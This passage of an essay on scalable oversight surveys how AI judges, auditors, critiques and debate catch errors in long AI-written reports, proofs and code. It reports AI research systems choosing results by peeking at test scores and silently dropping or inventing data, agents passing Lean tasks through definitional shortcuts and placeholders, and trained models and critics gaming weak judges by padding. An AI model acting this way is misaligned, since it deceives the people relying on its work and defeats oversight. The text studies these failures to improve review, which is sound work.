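In *ReportLogic*, Zhao, Huan and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing coherence. They sampled 300 AI-written research reports and had an AI model damage one aspect of a report's logic, for example by adding a contradiction or removing the reason connecting evidence to a conclusion. Two people checked that the rest of the report stayed almost the same. An AI judge then compared the damaged report with the original. A similar change to the bus report would be to delete the saving per kilometre on page 11 but keep the yearly saving that depends on it.

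The judges varied a lot in how often they failed to penalise the damage. DeepSeek-V3 failed often, whatever the type of damage, while GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet failed much less often. OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length, had particular trouble with missing reasons and with neighbouring passages that didn't connect. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it worked out the missing links for itself and then judged the repaired argument. Some human readers do something similar when they explain a contradiction away. The scores alone can't confirm that o3 did this. If it did, the weakness would be awkward, because the ability that helps a judge follow an argument would also help it fill in the gaps it should penalise.

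The researchers also made superficial changes that didn't affect the logic. Padding was the most effective at winning a judge's preference. Adding headings sometimes worked, as did relabelling the report's existing statements as "evidence". More cautious wording had the least effect.

Human annotators had particular trouble judging internal consistency. Three of them compared reports on eight qualities, using a rubric written for each pair. Their agreement on internal consistency was 0.42, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the other seven qualities, it ranged from 0.68 to 0.78. Contradictions can be easy to miss even when simple addition would reveal them. One report on Chinese society put 1%, 10%, 45% and 25% of households in four groups and another 80 million, about a quarter of the total, in a fifth. Those groups add up to about 106%, before counting the richest group.

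### What expert guidance adds

If AI judges lack the knowledge to spot a flaw, an expert could tell them what to look for. Han and colleagues had specialists write guidance for 50 report topics, in the form of statements a judge could check about what an adequate report should contain. They then compared five AI judges with human experts on 45 reports, adding one kind of help at a time. The last column shows how well the five judges agreed with one another, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

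| What the judges received | Pairs ranked as experts did | Correlation with experts | Agreement among judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Request for an overall judgment** | 68% | 0.63 | 0.46 |
| **Broad criteria added** | 77% | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| **Detailed rubric added** | 76% | 0.64 | 0.33 |
| **Expert guidance added** | 84% | 0.73 | 0.55 |

Guidance about the topic brought the judges closer to the experts and made the judges more consistent with one another. Breaking the broad criteria into 101 detailed items did not bring the judges closer to the experts. For comparison, two human experts ranked 79% of pairs the same way. The benefit of guidance fits the LongJudgeBench result for final answers, because the guidance works partly as an answer key. The guidance writers started from difficult exam questions whose answers they already knew. A transport economist could write "city buses here cover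 about 40,000 kilometres a year" as guidance for the bus report, but would have to know or look up the figure first.

With this guidance, the AI judge did distinguish presentation from substance. It gave reports by OpenAI's deep research system 7.5 out of 10 for format and style, 6.5 for structure and 5.3 for the soundness of the analysis.

The judge was less good at recognising reports with weak sources. GPT-5.2 without web access scored higher than the deep research system on both structure (7.2) and soundness (6.2). But it scored 2.1 on a separate check of whether sources supported the claims, compared with 7.0 for the deep research system. A model that can't search the web will naturally do badly on this check, and its claims may still be true. Even so, someone who saw only the judge's marks for soundness would have chosen the report with much less evidence behind it.

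### Errors that other reviewers missed

An AI model can also search for specific errors instead of giving a report a mark. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, built a system called OSVerify that separates finding a possible error from deciding whether it matters. The system looks for errors in a whole proof and in each half and quarter of it. It then checks each suspected error separately, several times, to decide whether it is real and serious enough to invalidate the proof. If enough of the checks confirm any single error, the system rejects the proof.

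Nie and colleagues wanted OSVerify to save experts' time without losing correct proofs, so they allowed it to reject at most 5% of the correct ones. They tested it on 59 flawed and 35 correct solutions to First Proof problems, using a deliberately weak model. When that model judged each solution 16 times and the researchers counted the votes, it accepted 64% of the flawed solutions. With OSVerify it accepted 42%, and further training reduced this to 38%. The researchers chose the cut-off for rejection using the same solutions, so the rates could be higher on new ones.

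With the symbols used earlier for judges (θ for the share of correct work, q₁ for the chance of accepting a correct piece and q₀ for the chance of rejecting a flawed one), the number of proofs an expert must read for each correct one that gets through is

1 + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀) / (θ × q₁).

If a tenth of the proofs are correct and the judge accepts 95% of those, an expert who reads only the accepted proofs would, with voting, read about seven for each correct one, and with OSVerify about five.

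Taking more votes from the same model helped only up to a point, because a model that misses an error once will often miss it again. Asking the model about a specific suspected error worked better, and such questions also help human readers.

Nie and colleagues ran OSVerify with stronger models on 11 OpenAI preprints, each claiming to solve a central problem in an area of mathematics. In every preprint, it found mistakes that OpenAI's own models had overlooked and that human experts confirmed. The main conclusions held after the mistakes were corrected, so a referee who accepted the papers would have accepted correct results with flawed proofs.

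OSVerify also found an error in a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory that had been open for more than 50 years. Human reviewers had missed the error, and so had 12 rounds of AI review by models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Liu (2026) in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*. OSVerify was running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is older than some of the models that had missed the error, so its search method probably mattered more than the model's strength.

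Liu describes a similar case involving a conjecture posed by the mathematician Joel Kamnitzer. GPT-6 Pro drafted a proof, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, reviewed it. OSVerify then found a major error. After GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, three more reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found no errors, but OSVerify found another one that invalidated the proof.

Liu helped build OSVerify and write the Manin proof, and developers are more likely to publicise a tool's successes than its failures. These cases show that OSVerify can find errors that others miss, but not how many errors it misses or how many false alarms experts had to dismiss. Nie and colleagues note that earlier AI checkers found real errors in published papers but also raised many false alarms.

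The most direct comparison between AI models and people uses medical papers. Geekweek's *Koniec błędów w pracach medycznych?* (2026), a Polish news report, describes a preprint in which researchers gave 15 AI models the same clinical trial reports with planted errors that 607 BMJ reviewers had read for the 2008 study. The models found between 53% and 96% of the errors, compared with 27% for the human reviewers. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, found up to 99% of the errors in some newer papers. Each paper took between 1.4 and 16.3 minutes.

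The figure of 27% fits the original results, in which reviewers found a little under three of the nine major errors and about one of the five minor ones. But the comparison is somewhat unfair to the reviewers, who may have stopped listing errors once they had enough reasons to reject a paper, whereas an AI model can keep going. A model that makes fifty criticisms of every paper will catch many of the planted errors, so its detection rate means little without its rate of false alarms. The older trial reports may also have been in the models' training data, although that would not explain good results on new papers.

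Even with those reservations, the gap is large. The weakest of the 15 models found about twice as many errors as the average reviewer. All of these papers were professionally written, so polished writing evidently did not stop the models from finding standard faults in trial design.

### Whether people and AI judges miss the same errors

An AI judge helps a human reviewer most when it catches errors the reviewer misses. Suppose the reviewer misses 70% of the errors in a paper and the AI judge misses 20%. If their misses are independent, 14% of the errors will get past both. But if the reviewer also misses every error the AI judge misses, 20% will get past both, and the reviewer will catch nothing that the AI judge didn't.

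The best model missed about 4% of the errors planted in medical papers, so it and the human reviewers can have missed at most about 4% in common. Most of the planted errors were textbook faults, such as biased randomisation.

The Manin draft suggests more overlap where errors are subtle. If each of the 12 rounds of AI review had an independent 20% chance of finding the error, the chance of all 12 missing it would be 0.8¹², or about 7%. More likely, the error was hard for all of those models in the same way, and it was evidently hard for people too. This is a single case, and Liu and the other developers had an obvious reason to write about it. Neither this case nor the benchmarks measure how often people and AI judges miss the same errors in long work.

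Training for approval could also give AI judges the human bias toward polished work, and a judge trained on other models' verdicts can inherit their biases. Zhao and colleagues trained a judge on cases where three other AI models had reached the same verdict. It agreed with human annotators more often than any of the 16 models they compared it with, but padding still influenced its verdicts, perhaps because the three models had the same bias.

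If its training data covered roughly how far city buses drive in a year, an AI judge might flag the 60,000 kilometres on page 4, as a transport economist would. But a judge trained on the same kind of web page that led to the report's error could also accept the figure.

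## Checking claims and work records instead of the finished text

To catch the wrong distance in the bus report, a reviewer has to compare it with the transit agency's records, or at least find out where the model got it. That takes longer than reading the report, so the reviewer has to choose what to check.

### What logs and code reveal

In *The more you automate, the less you see*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026) measured how much a work record adds to a finished paper. They studied Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two automated research systems that plan machine-learning experiments, run them and write them up. The systems had to develop a method for predicting whether a hidden rule accepts or rejects a row of coloured shapes, a problem invented for the study so that it could not have appeared in their training data. The researchers then looked for four pitfalls in the systems'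 work.

| Pitfall | How the researchers tested for it | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| **Choosing convenient benchmarks** | Offered 20 test sets of known difficulty and asked for four | Agent Laboratory mostly took the first four on the list. The AI Scientist v2 favoured easy ones when it could see the best existing scores. |
| **Data leakage** (using test data in training) | Mislabelled 20% or 30% of the test examples, which limits honest accuracy to 80% or 70% | No clear leakage, but both systems often dropped or invented data without disclosing it in the paper |
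| **Metric misuse** | Offered two equally valid measures that gave different scores | No clear sign of deliberate misuse, but the order of the measures influenced Agent Laboratory, and The AI Scientist v2 often used others |
| **Selecting results afterwards** | Swapped the test scores of five finished candidates and left their training results alone | Both systems shifted towards candidates with high test scores |

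The last pitfall was the most serious. Agent Laboratory chose the candidate with the best training results 78.5% of the time, but only 43.5% of the time when that candidate had the worst test score. Under the same condition, the AI Scientist v2 chose the candidate with the worst training results in nearly half of its runs. In both systems, the component that selects which experiment to report has access to the test scores, which researchers are supposed to use only once, at the end.

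A reader cannot detect this kind of selection in the finished paper. Suppose a new method is no better than the old one, but each experiment has a 5% chance of making it look better by luck. If a system runs 20 experiments, the chance that at least one looks like a success is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

If an AI system runs 20 experiments and only one succeeds, a paper about that one can report every number accurately and still read exactly as it would if the system had run no others. The result means much less given the other 19 experiments, which are recorded in the logs.

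Luo and colleagues had an AI auditor check a set of projects, half of them flawed, for the four pitfalls and for undisclosed changes to the data. The auditor was right 53.7% of the time when it had only the paper, barely better than guessing, and 81.5% of the time when it also had the logs and code. The published scores imply that it missed roughly two-thirds of the flawed projects in the first case and a fifth in the second. It also wrongly flagged about a sixth of the clean projects with the logs and code, down from a quarter with the paper alone.

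This comparison, which the FARS study lacked, used an AI model in place of human reviewers. The 81.5% is probably optimistic for everyday use. The researchers gave the auditor rules for recognising each pitfall, and they had inserted some of the flaws themselves because the two systems rarely or never produced them. Finding faults would be harder without knowing what kind to expect. The 53.7% applies only to faults that leave little trace in the paper.

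### Which claims to check

A reviewer without logs can still check individual claims against outside sources. If a share p of the claims is wrong, the chance that n random checks include at least one wrong claim is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If 5% of a report's claims are wrong, a reviewer who checks 59 claims at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one error. In a report of only 200 claims, the chance is about 97%, because the reviewer never draws the same claim twice. At ten minutes a claim, the 59 checks take almost ten hours.

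The same effort is much less likely to catch a single decisive error. If one claim in 200 is wrong, 59 random checks have about a 30% chance (59/200) of including it. A 95% chance would require 190 checks, or about 32 hours. Reviewers can also miss errors in the claims they check. Specialists who examined single claims in AI-written reports accepted between 27.5% and 47% of the planted errors. If a reviewer recognises a wrong claim only 60% of the time, 59 checks have about an 18% chance of exposing the decisive error.

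Random checks are good for estimating how careful the author was, but they can miss several errors. If a reviewer checks 59 random claims from a report with 200 and finds them all true, as many as eight of the others could still plausibly be false.

To protect the decision, the reviewer should work backwards from the recommendation. In the bus report, the recommendation depends on how long the city keeps its buses (ten years) and on the payback time, which is calculated from the extra price (€240,000), the yearly distance (60,000 kilometres) and the saving per kilometre (€0.50). Checking these four figures takes about 40 minutes.

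The calculation also shows how accurate each figure has to be. With the other three unchanged, the payback time reaches ten years if the distance falls by 20% to 48,000 kilometres, the saving falls by 20% to €0.40, or the price rises by 25% to €300,000. An error of that size in any of them would remove the case for buying, but a 2% difference between the report and the agency's records would not matter.

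Working backwards doesn't reveal what the author left out. If the report never mentions the cost of chargers, the reviewer has no claim about it to check. The reviewer may also overlook a figure the conclusion depends on, so a few random checks are still worth adding to the four.

### Running code instead of reading it

A reviewer can run software as well as read it. In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (October 2026), Guo, Gu and colleagues tested how much running the code helps AI reviewers that are older or smaller than the model whose work they judge. The reviewers mostly judged patches, or code changes, that GPT-5.4 had written to fix reported problems in open-source software. Hidden official tests determined which patches were correct.

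The most common fault was an omission. In one case, the patch was supposed to make a function accept only True and False. It added a check that looked right, and a test. But Python treats the number 1 as equal to True, so the function still accepted 1. The smallest reviewer, Llama-3.1 8B, accepted all nine omissions in a preliminary set when it read only the patch.

The researchers also gave the reviewers organised notes on each patch, which listed the requirements, the changed code and what might be missing. Nobody had checked these notes. In another condition, the reviewers received the official test results. The last row of the table shows a system that had to make its own checks. Llama-3.1 8B decided the cases that those checks left open.

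| Reviewer and evidence | Defective patches rejected | Good patches rejected |
|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3.1 8B, unchecked notes** | 70% | 75% |
| **Llama-3.1 8B, official test results** | 98% | 0% |
| **GPT-4.1, unchecked notes** | 69% | 62% |
| **GPT-4.1, official test results** | 100% | 0% |
| **Automatic checks, then Llama-3.1 8B** | 76% | 66% |

The unchecked notes made reviewers suspicious of good and bad patches alike. With the official test results, two of the six reviewers judged every patch correctly, but those same tests had defined which patches were correct, so the reviewers had effectively been given the answers. This condition shows what a weak reviewer could do if someone else supplied a decisive check. Even then, one reviewer, Qwen-2.5 72B, rejected 47% of the good patches.

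The system in the last row is closer to what a software team could use. It first rejected patches that changed nothing or caused errors that an automatic analysis could detect. It then had an AI model write a test, and kept the test only if the unrepaired code failed it. The system performed poorly, rejecting 21 of the 32 good patches and rejecting defective patches only about ten percentage points more often than good ones. In 19 of those 21 mistakes, the automatic checks had not settled the case, and Llama had to judge it from unchecked evidence.

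Passing a generated test was also weak evidence that a patch was correct. Only 30% of the patches that the system accepted for passing one were correct, about the same share as among all patches that changed any code. Failing was somewhat more informative, since 82% of the patches rejected for that reason were defective. Guo and colleagues conclude that a failure can support rejection but that one passing test cannot establish correctness. Wen's evaluators had the same difficulty when they relied on a few tests of their own.

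For the bus report, the equivalent would be to rerun the calculation in a spreadsheet. This would expose a slip on page 19 but not the wrong distance on page 4.

### Formal proofs and what they prove

If the proof checker Lean accepts a mathematical proof that uses no unproved assumptions, the proof is correct unless Lean itself has a bug. Nobody has to trust the author or find the argument convincing, so polished writing doesn't affect the result.

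Lean checks a proof only against its formal statement, which may differ from what the author meant to prove. If someone defines "prime" in a way that includes every odd number, Lean will accept a proof that 9 is prime. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) describes a project in which 34 of 71 Lean tasks passed through a shortcut in a definition instead of a real proof. It also cites a study in which auditors rejected 19 of 44 accepted proofs because they contained a placeholder that makes Lean assume the result.

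Lean can list every assumption a proof uses, which makes placeholders easy to catch, but a misleading definition doesn't appear on that list. A statement can also be trivially true. In a formalisation of work on kinetic theory, Lean accepted a statement about a class of functions, and a human reviewer then noticed that the class contained only the zero function.

A person or another model has to compare the formal statement with the intended claim. This takes much less work than refereeing the proof, because the statement and its definitions are usually far shorter. When Gusev and Bernal Neira released a large body of agent-produced research, including Lean proofs, they had not yet made this comparison themselves. They say that, for now, each proof establishes its formal statement but not necessarily the claim in the draft.

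Translating a proof into Lean used to take experts months or years. In September 2026, OpenAI's agents took 17 hours to formalise and check their 166-page written proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. The effort required is therefore a weaker objection than it was, at least for a company with thousands of agents. But the method works only for claims that can be stated formally. Lean could confirm that a distance of 60,000 kilometres implies a payback time of eight years, but not that the buses drive that far.

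### Proofs in labelled pieces

Where full formalisation is impractical, an AI model can rewrite a proof in a stricter form of ordinary language, which Barkallah and colleagues call pseudo-formalization. The model divides the proof into modules, each with its own premises, argument and conclusion, and records which modules rely on which. The same model then checks each module separately, assuming that the results the module relies on are correct. A further step determines which of the objections raised in these checks matter. The procedure can run several times, with a proof passing only if every run accepts it.

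Separating the modules makes it easier to notice when an argument uses more than an earlier step established. In a flawed solution to a 2024 olympiad problem, one step showed that a set could not contain both a number and its negative. A later step took this to mean that all the nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign. That doesn't follow, because the set could contain 1 and −2. Someone reading the whole proof might remember the earlier result only roughly and miss the error. The checker had the exact statement and flagged the step.

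On 16 refereed solutions to First Proof problems, a single run of the method found 66% of the errors that the referees had identified, compared with 54% when the model read the original proof. There were only 24 errors, so the difference is about three errors. About three-quarters of the model's objections were right in both cases. A larger test used 100 mathematics papers whose authors had later acknowledged mistakes. The method again did better than direct reading, but after eight runs both still missed roughly 40% of the known errors. That test used GPT-5.4 mini, so current models may miss fewer.

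Pseudo-formalization lacks Lean's guarantee, because a language model still decides whether each step is valid. The rewriting can also change the proof. A model that fills in a missing reason while translating would pass a repaired argument to the checker, hiding the original gap. Barkallah and colleagues reduce this risk by having a model compare the two versions and correct differences.

They expect the approach to work in other fields, but have tested it only on mathematics. For the bus report, it would at least make the weak point visible. The module with the conclusion "€30,000 a year" would have to list 60,000 kilometres as a premise, and the official could ask where that figure came from.

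### When the work record misleads

A work record can be even longer than the report it supports, and an AI model may have written much of it. Its plans, explanations and confident summaries can fit together as well as the pages of the report do, so a reviewer who reads the record for an overall impression can be misled by coherence in the same way.

The coding experiment supports this objection. Guo and colleagues also gave reviewers the complete record of GPT-5.4's work, but none of the six achieved their best balance between catching defects and accepting good patches with it. One of them, Qwen-2.5 32B, caught only 17% of omissions this way. Luo's auditor did much better with full logs, probably because it was told what to look for and the logs contained the evidence. Selective reporting is visible in a log of 20 experiments, but a missing check is harder to spot because the log has no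 entry for it.

Better organisation can make a record easier to use. *Artifact-Centered Claim-Aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (Yin, Du and colleagues, 2026) proposes that research systems record each claim separately and link it to the exact value that supports it and to the result of any check. If a paper claimed an improvement of 4.2 percentage points but the linked log showed a smaller one, a reviewer could find the mismatch by listing all unsupported claims. The record would also keep rejected candidates and failed replications. The paper describes a design without testing it, so how much it would help has not yet been measured.

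Links of this kind would not expose an error repeated throughout the record. Dong (2026) tested this in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* with 74 small research reports, each with a program, a log and a results file. He introduced a fault that made these documents disagree in 49 cases, and wrote the same wrong number into the log, the results and the report in the other 25. An automatic check that traced every reported number to its source flagged all 49 inconsistent reports and none of the 25 consistent ones.

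An AI auditor flagged 23 of those 25 and gave a sound reason in 21 cases. It usually worked out the answer from the code, and in one case it calculated a value of 1 where the report gave 1,000. Rerunning the programs missed only four faults, all in results so close to zero that the wrong value fell within the permitted margin of error. Both methods caught these errors by recalculating the number, without relying on agreement between documents.

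A record is useful mainly because it lets someone repeat the work or look up its sources. The official can't check a log entry that reads "annual distance confirmed", but if the entry includes the address of the web page, the official can open it and see that it describes another city. The record must also be complete. Luo and colleagues accept that an auditor can miss misconduct that doesn't appear in the logs or code.

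### Checking before the work is finished

A reviewer who approves the distance before the model starts calculating considers one figure instead of 30 pages. Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, tested early checks of this kind in social science. AI agents carried out complete studies using four large datasets, including population registers from Qing-dynasty China. In one version, the agents did every stage on their own. In the other, fixed programs prepared the data and did the statistics, and a person had to approve the research question, the method for establishing cause and effect, and the final paper.

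Three experts found critical failures in 72 of 100 studies without these controls and in 16 of 100 with them. Both versions used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The improvement was largest for the Qing registers, which hardly appear in the published literature and were probably the least familiar to the model.

The change included both human approvals and fixed programs, and a smaller experiment of 80 runs suggested that each helped. The person could also refuse to release a bad paper, which wasn't possible in the other version. Experts still found the method for establishing cause and effect credible in only 65% of the controlled studies. Zhu and colleagues did not record how much time the approvals took.

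### What automated auditors miss

Because work records are long, Luo and colleagues suggest that AI models do much of the auditing. Dong measured how well this works for short computer programs that had passed their visible tests, using an auditing model from a different company than the model that wrote the code. The auditor flagged 10.7% of the defective programs when it read each program once. After eight separate readings, it had flagged 30.0% of them at least once, but also 16.0% of the correct programs.

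Unclear instructions for the programs were part of the problem. Several auditors together missed 57 of the 110 defective programs. In 44 of those cases, two AI raters agreed that the instructions did not settle what the program should do. An auditor of the bus report would be in the same position if the city had never said whether to count the cost of chargers.

The wording of the task also changed the auditor's verdicts. For scientific code, the auditor first received a description of a whole research problem, though each program had to solve only one step. It flagged 87.7% of the defective programs and 68.7% of the correct ones. When the description named the step, those figures fell to 72.8% and 36.0%.

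Simple automatic checks can catch some of what an AI auditor misses. In 140 data tables with planted faults, a program that checked the values against the documentation found 92 faults, the AI auditor found 65, and the two together found 112. The auditor noticed that three atoms whose radii differed by 135 picometres could not have an average radius of 1.6. But it missed every table with duplicated rows, which a program can find immediately.

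Dong worked alone, and AI models made all the ratings that needed judgment. His studies of reports and data used small files and mostly planted faults. His main auditor was not the strongest model available. A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, did better, but it still missed most of the defective short programs. After four readings, it flagged 32.7% of them, along with 10.7% of the correct ones.

### Planting errors to test the reviewers

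An organisation can measure how well its review process catches errors by planting mistakes in some of the work it sends to reviewers and counting how many they find. The BMJ did this as research, but a city or a software company could do it routinely with copies of ordinary reports, correcting the copies before anyone uses them.

Reviewers can also use the result to estimate how many real errors remain. Suppose they find 30 of 40 planted errors, or 75%, and 12 real errors in the same reports. If real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, the reports contained about 12/0.75 = 16 real errors, so about four remain. With only 40 planted errors, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 86%, which puts the total number of real errors between 14 and 20.

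The weak point is the assumption that real errors are as easy to find as planted ones. People tend to plant errors that are easy to describe, such as a wrong unit or a biased sample, and reviewers may find those more easily. AI models found most of the planted errors in the BMJ's trial reports. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025) used 91 real errors that had led to corrections or retractions of published papers, and the best model found 21.1% of them. That model was much older than the ones tested on the BMJ reports, so the gap overstates the difference between planted and real errors.

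Reviewers also need some reports without planted errors, so that the organisation can count false alarms. These reports must have no accidental errors either. Dong's auditor flagged 12 of 74 reports that he had built as correct, and when he read the objections, he found that eight identified real defects in his own materials. Counting those eight as false alarms would have tripled the auditor's false-alarm count, from four to 12.

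A second reviewer can recheck a random sample of past decisions, as Gusev and Bernal Neira suggest for comparisons between formal statements and intended claims. This measures how well the first reviewer catches real errors, but it misses any that both reviewers overlook.

The way someone plants an error also determines which skill the test measures. If the city changed the distance on page 4 of a correct report and left the later pages alone, a reviewer could catch the error by noticing that page 11 no longer matched. To test whether its reviewers would catch the error in the bus report, the city would have to carry the wrong distance through to the recommendation.

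## What this means for scalable oversight

How much a reviewer's mistakes matter depends on what someone does with the verdicts. The city needs a verdict on one report, but a developer may also use verdicts to measure how good a model is or to train it.

### Three uses of a review

Wrongly accepting the bus report would lead to one bad purchase at most, and the official can still prevent it by looking up the distance before signing. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that a person in this position hears from only one model, which argues for its own answer. Researchers call this consultancy and often use it as a baseline to compare other schemes against.

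An evaluator who measures a model needs only the average over many reports, so individual mistakes matter less if their rates are known. The formula that Lee, Zeng and colleagues give for a judge's acceptance rate also works in reverse. If their example judge, which accepts 90% of correct work and 30% of flawed work, accepts a share p of a model's reports, the share that is correct is

θ = (p − 0.3) / (0.9 − 0.3).

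This correction fails if a model's flawed reports are more convincing than those used to measure the judge. Suppose half of a model's reports are correct, and the judge accepts 50% of the flawed ones. The judge then accepts 70% of all reports, and the formula wrongly implies that 67% of them are correct.

In training, the reviewer's verdicts change what the model writes. Suppose a reviewer accepts 20% of flawed reports that contradict themselves and 60% of flawed reports that are coherent. At first only a tenth of the flawed reports are coherent, so the false positive rate is 24%. Suppose also that each round of training multiplies the relative frequency of each kind of flawed report by its acceptance rate. After four rounds, nine-tenths of the flawed reports are coherent and the false positive rate is 56%, although the reviewer's standards have not changed. Real training is more complicated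 and also rewards correct reports, but it still favors coherent flawed reports over self-contradictory ones.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) points out that wrongly rejecting good work during training only withholds a reward, while wrongly accepting bad work teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, observed the problem in mathematics. They trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash, using approval from a weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the reward. The judge's approval kept rising, but the share of correct answers peaked at 72.6% and then fell. The researchers could see this because they had an answer key. A developer without one would have seen only the rising approval and would not have known when to stop training. *Who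 Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) likewise found that AI judges of school mathematics were easy to exploit in training.

### What each scheme shows the judge

Researchers have proposed several ways to give a judge more than an impression of the finished artifact.

| Scheme | What the judge sees | What training rewards | How coherence can stand in for correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Direct rating** | The finished work | A high rating | A consistent report hides a wrong figure |
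| **Critique** | The work and a list of suspected faults | Work that survives criticism, and critiques that people find useful | A plausible critique describes a fault that isn't there, or misses the real one |
| **Debate** | Two models arguing for and against an answer | Winning the judge's verdict | The better-presented case wins |
| **Decomposition** | One small part of the task at a time | Good answers to the parts | The parts fit together but share a false premise |
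| **Step-by-step supervision** | Each intermediate step | Steps that look sound | Later steps follow correctly from an earlier mistake |
| **Prover-verifier training** | A solution written for easy checking | Correct solutions that a weaker model accepts | The text becomes easier to follow without giving the judge a way to check it |

Wen and colleagues tested direct rating and found that people accepted more wrong answers after a model had been trained for approval. The other schemes are meant to weaken that effect.

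### Critiques

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh et al., 2022) describes an early OpenAI experiment with a model trained to point out flaws in short summaries of stories and articles. People had deliberately written some of the summaries with a hard-to-notice flaw. Reviewers found that flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time when shown eight AI-written critiques. The critiques made reviewers only slightly slower and barely changed the share of their criticisms that was valid. Even with the critiques, reviewers missed more than half of the planted flaws in texts about a paragraph long. Tests also suggested that the models could sometimes recognise a flawed answer without being able to explain what was wrong with it.

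In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a model called CriticGPT to critique code. A person who rates a critique may not know whether an obscure objection is right, so the researchers first had contractors insert subtle bugs into the code. The contractors who rated the critiques then knew of at least one real bug that a good critique should mention.

CriticGPT found many more planted bugs than human reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. On code with errors an AI model had made naturally, people preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. But CriticGPT invented more problems than the human reviewers, and models that invented more bugs also tended to catch more real ones. People working with CriticGPT wrote critiques about as thorough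 as those it wrote alone, with fewer invented problems.

The researchers also ran the critic on answers in ChatGPT's training data that a first rater had called "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a second rater who saw its critique lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. Without critiques, second raters did so in only 6% of cases. This comparison somewhat overstates the critic's benefit, because the 24% covers only answers in which the critic reported a problem, and some raters may have accepted a problem it invented.

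McAleese and colleagues used short pieces of code and did not study errors spread over many lines. They also assumed that better reviews would lead to a better model, because testing this would have been too expensive.

Someone still has to judge the critiques. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) proposes that models also criticise critiques, so that a person can judge a narrower question. An objection to the bus report might be that the distance on page 4 has no source, and a critique of that objection might give the address of a web page as the source. The official could then check the web page without reading the rest of the report.

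### Debate

In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a form of oversight. Two AI models argue for opposing answers, a judge picks the winner, and training rewards the model that wins. They hoped a true claim would be easier to defend than a false one, because the opponent can expose a falsehood.

By 2024, the results on debate were mixed. According to Elasky and colleagues, debate helped when the debaters could quote a passage that the judge could not see, as in an experiment by Khan and colleagues. It helped less when the judge could see everything, as in a later study by Kenton's group. Some of the early gains therefore came from giving the judge evidence rather than from helping the judge reason. That would still help the official, whose main problem is that the report does not include the transit agency's records.

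A larger experiment with people gave encouraging results. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about a little-known development in science or technology, before and after reading an AI debate. The researchers ensured that about half of the judges began with a mistaken belief about the topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single AI adviser, which argued for the true statement in some sessions and the false one in others, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

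This is good evidence that debate corrected some false beliefs. It is weaker evidence that debate works better than a single adviser, because the debate group started lower and had more room to improve. Judging from the percentages, one group probably had about 90 judges and the other about 80, so the final nine-point gap has a margin of error of about 15 points. After the debate, 42% of judges still chose the false statement. Debate didn't reliably help AI judges either. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%. That fall could be due to chance.

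Elasky and colleagues studied when debate helps an AI judge. They used programming problems and visual puzzles, and the critic could agree with the proposed answer. In three of the five pairings of a strong model with a weaker judge, debate reduced the judge's false positive rate by 7.3 to 10 percentage points, compared with hearing from the proposer alone. Debate had no measurable effect in the other two.

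In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic had no clear advantage, and the judge tended to report the disagreement without investigating it. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. A single critique gave nearly all of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

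Kenton and colleagues tested debate in training by adding a critic to their mathematics experiment. Peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when the model trained on an answer key. Debate therefore closed

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 45%

of the gap. More importantly, accuracy stayed close to its peak as training continued, so a developer would not have needed an answer key to know when to stop.

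However, the critic also learned to exploit the judge's preference for length. In early runs, its critiques kept getting longer and it won almost every case. The researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words, and they think this kind of training will probably go wrong without a similar restriction. But the limit also keeps a critic from explaining a complicated error properly.

People can be swayed in similar ways. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues had 369 people each read a debate about who was guilty in a detective story. In some versions, one side used jargon, padding, logical fallacies or an early framing of the case that its later speeches kept returning to. These techniques moved verdicts toward that side by 8.6 percentage points, whether it was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. No technique had a statistically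 reliable effect on its own.

The effect could be smaller in a live debate. The researchers rewrote only one side's speeches, so the opponent never had a chance to point out a fallacy. They also kept only versions that had already swayed at least one AI judge. But the effect could be larger if a model were trained to persuade, because the researchers used only prompts to produce these techniques, and training would give a model many more attempts to find what works.

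### When nobody can find the flaw

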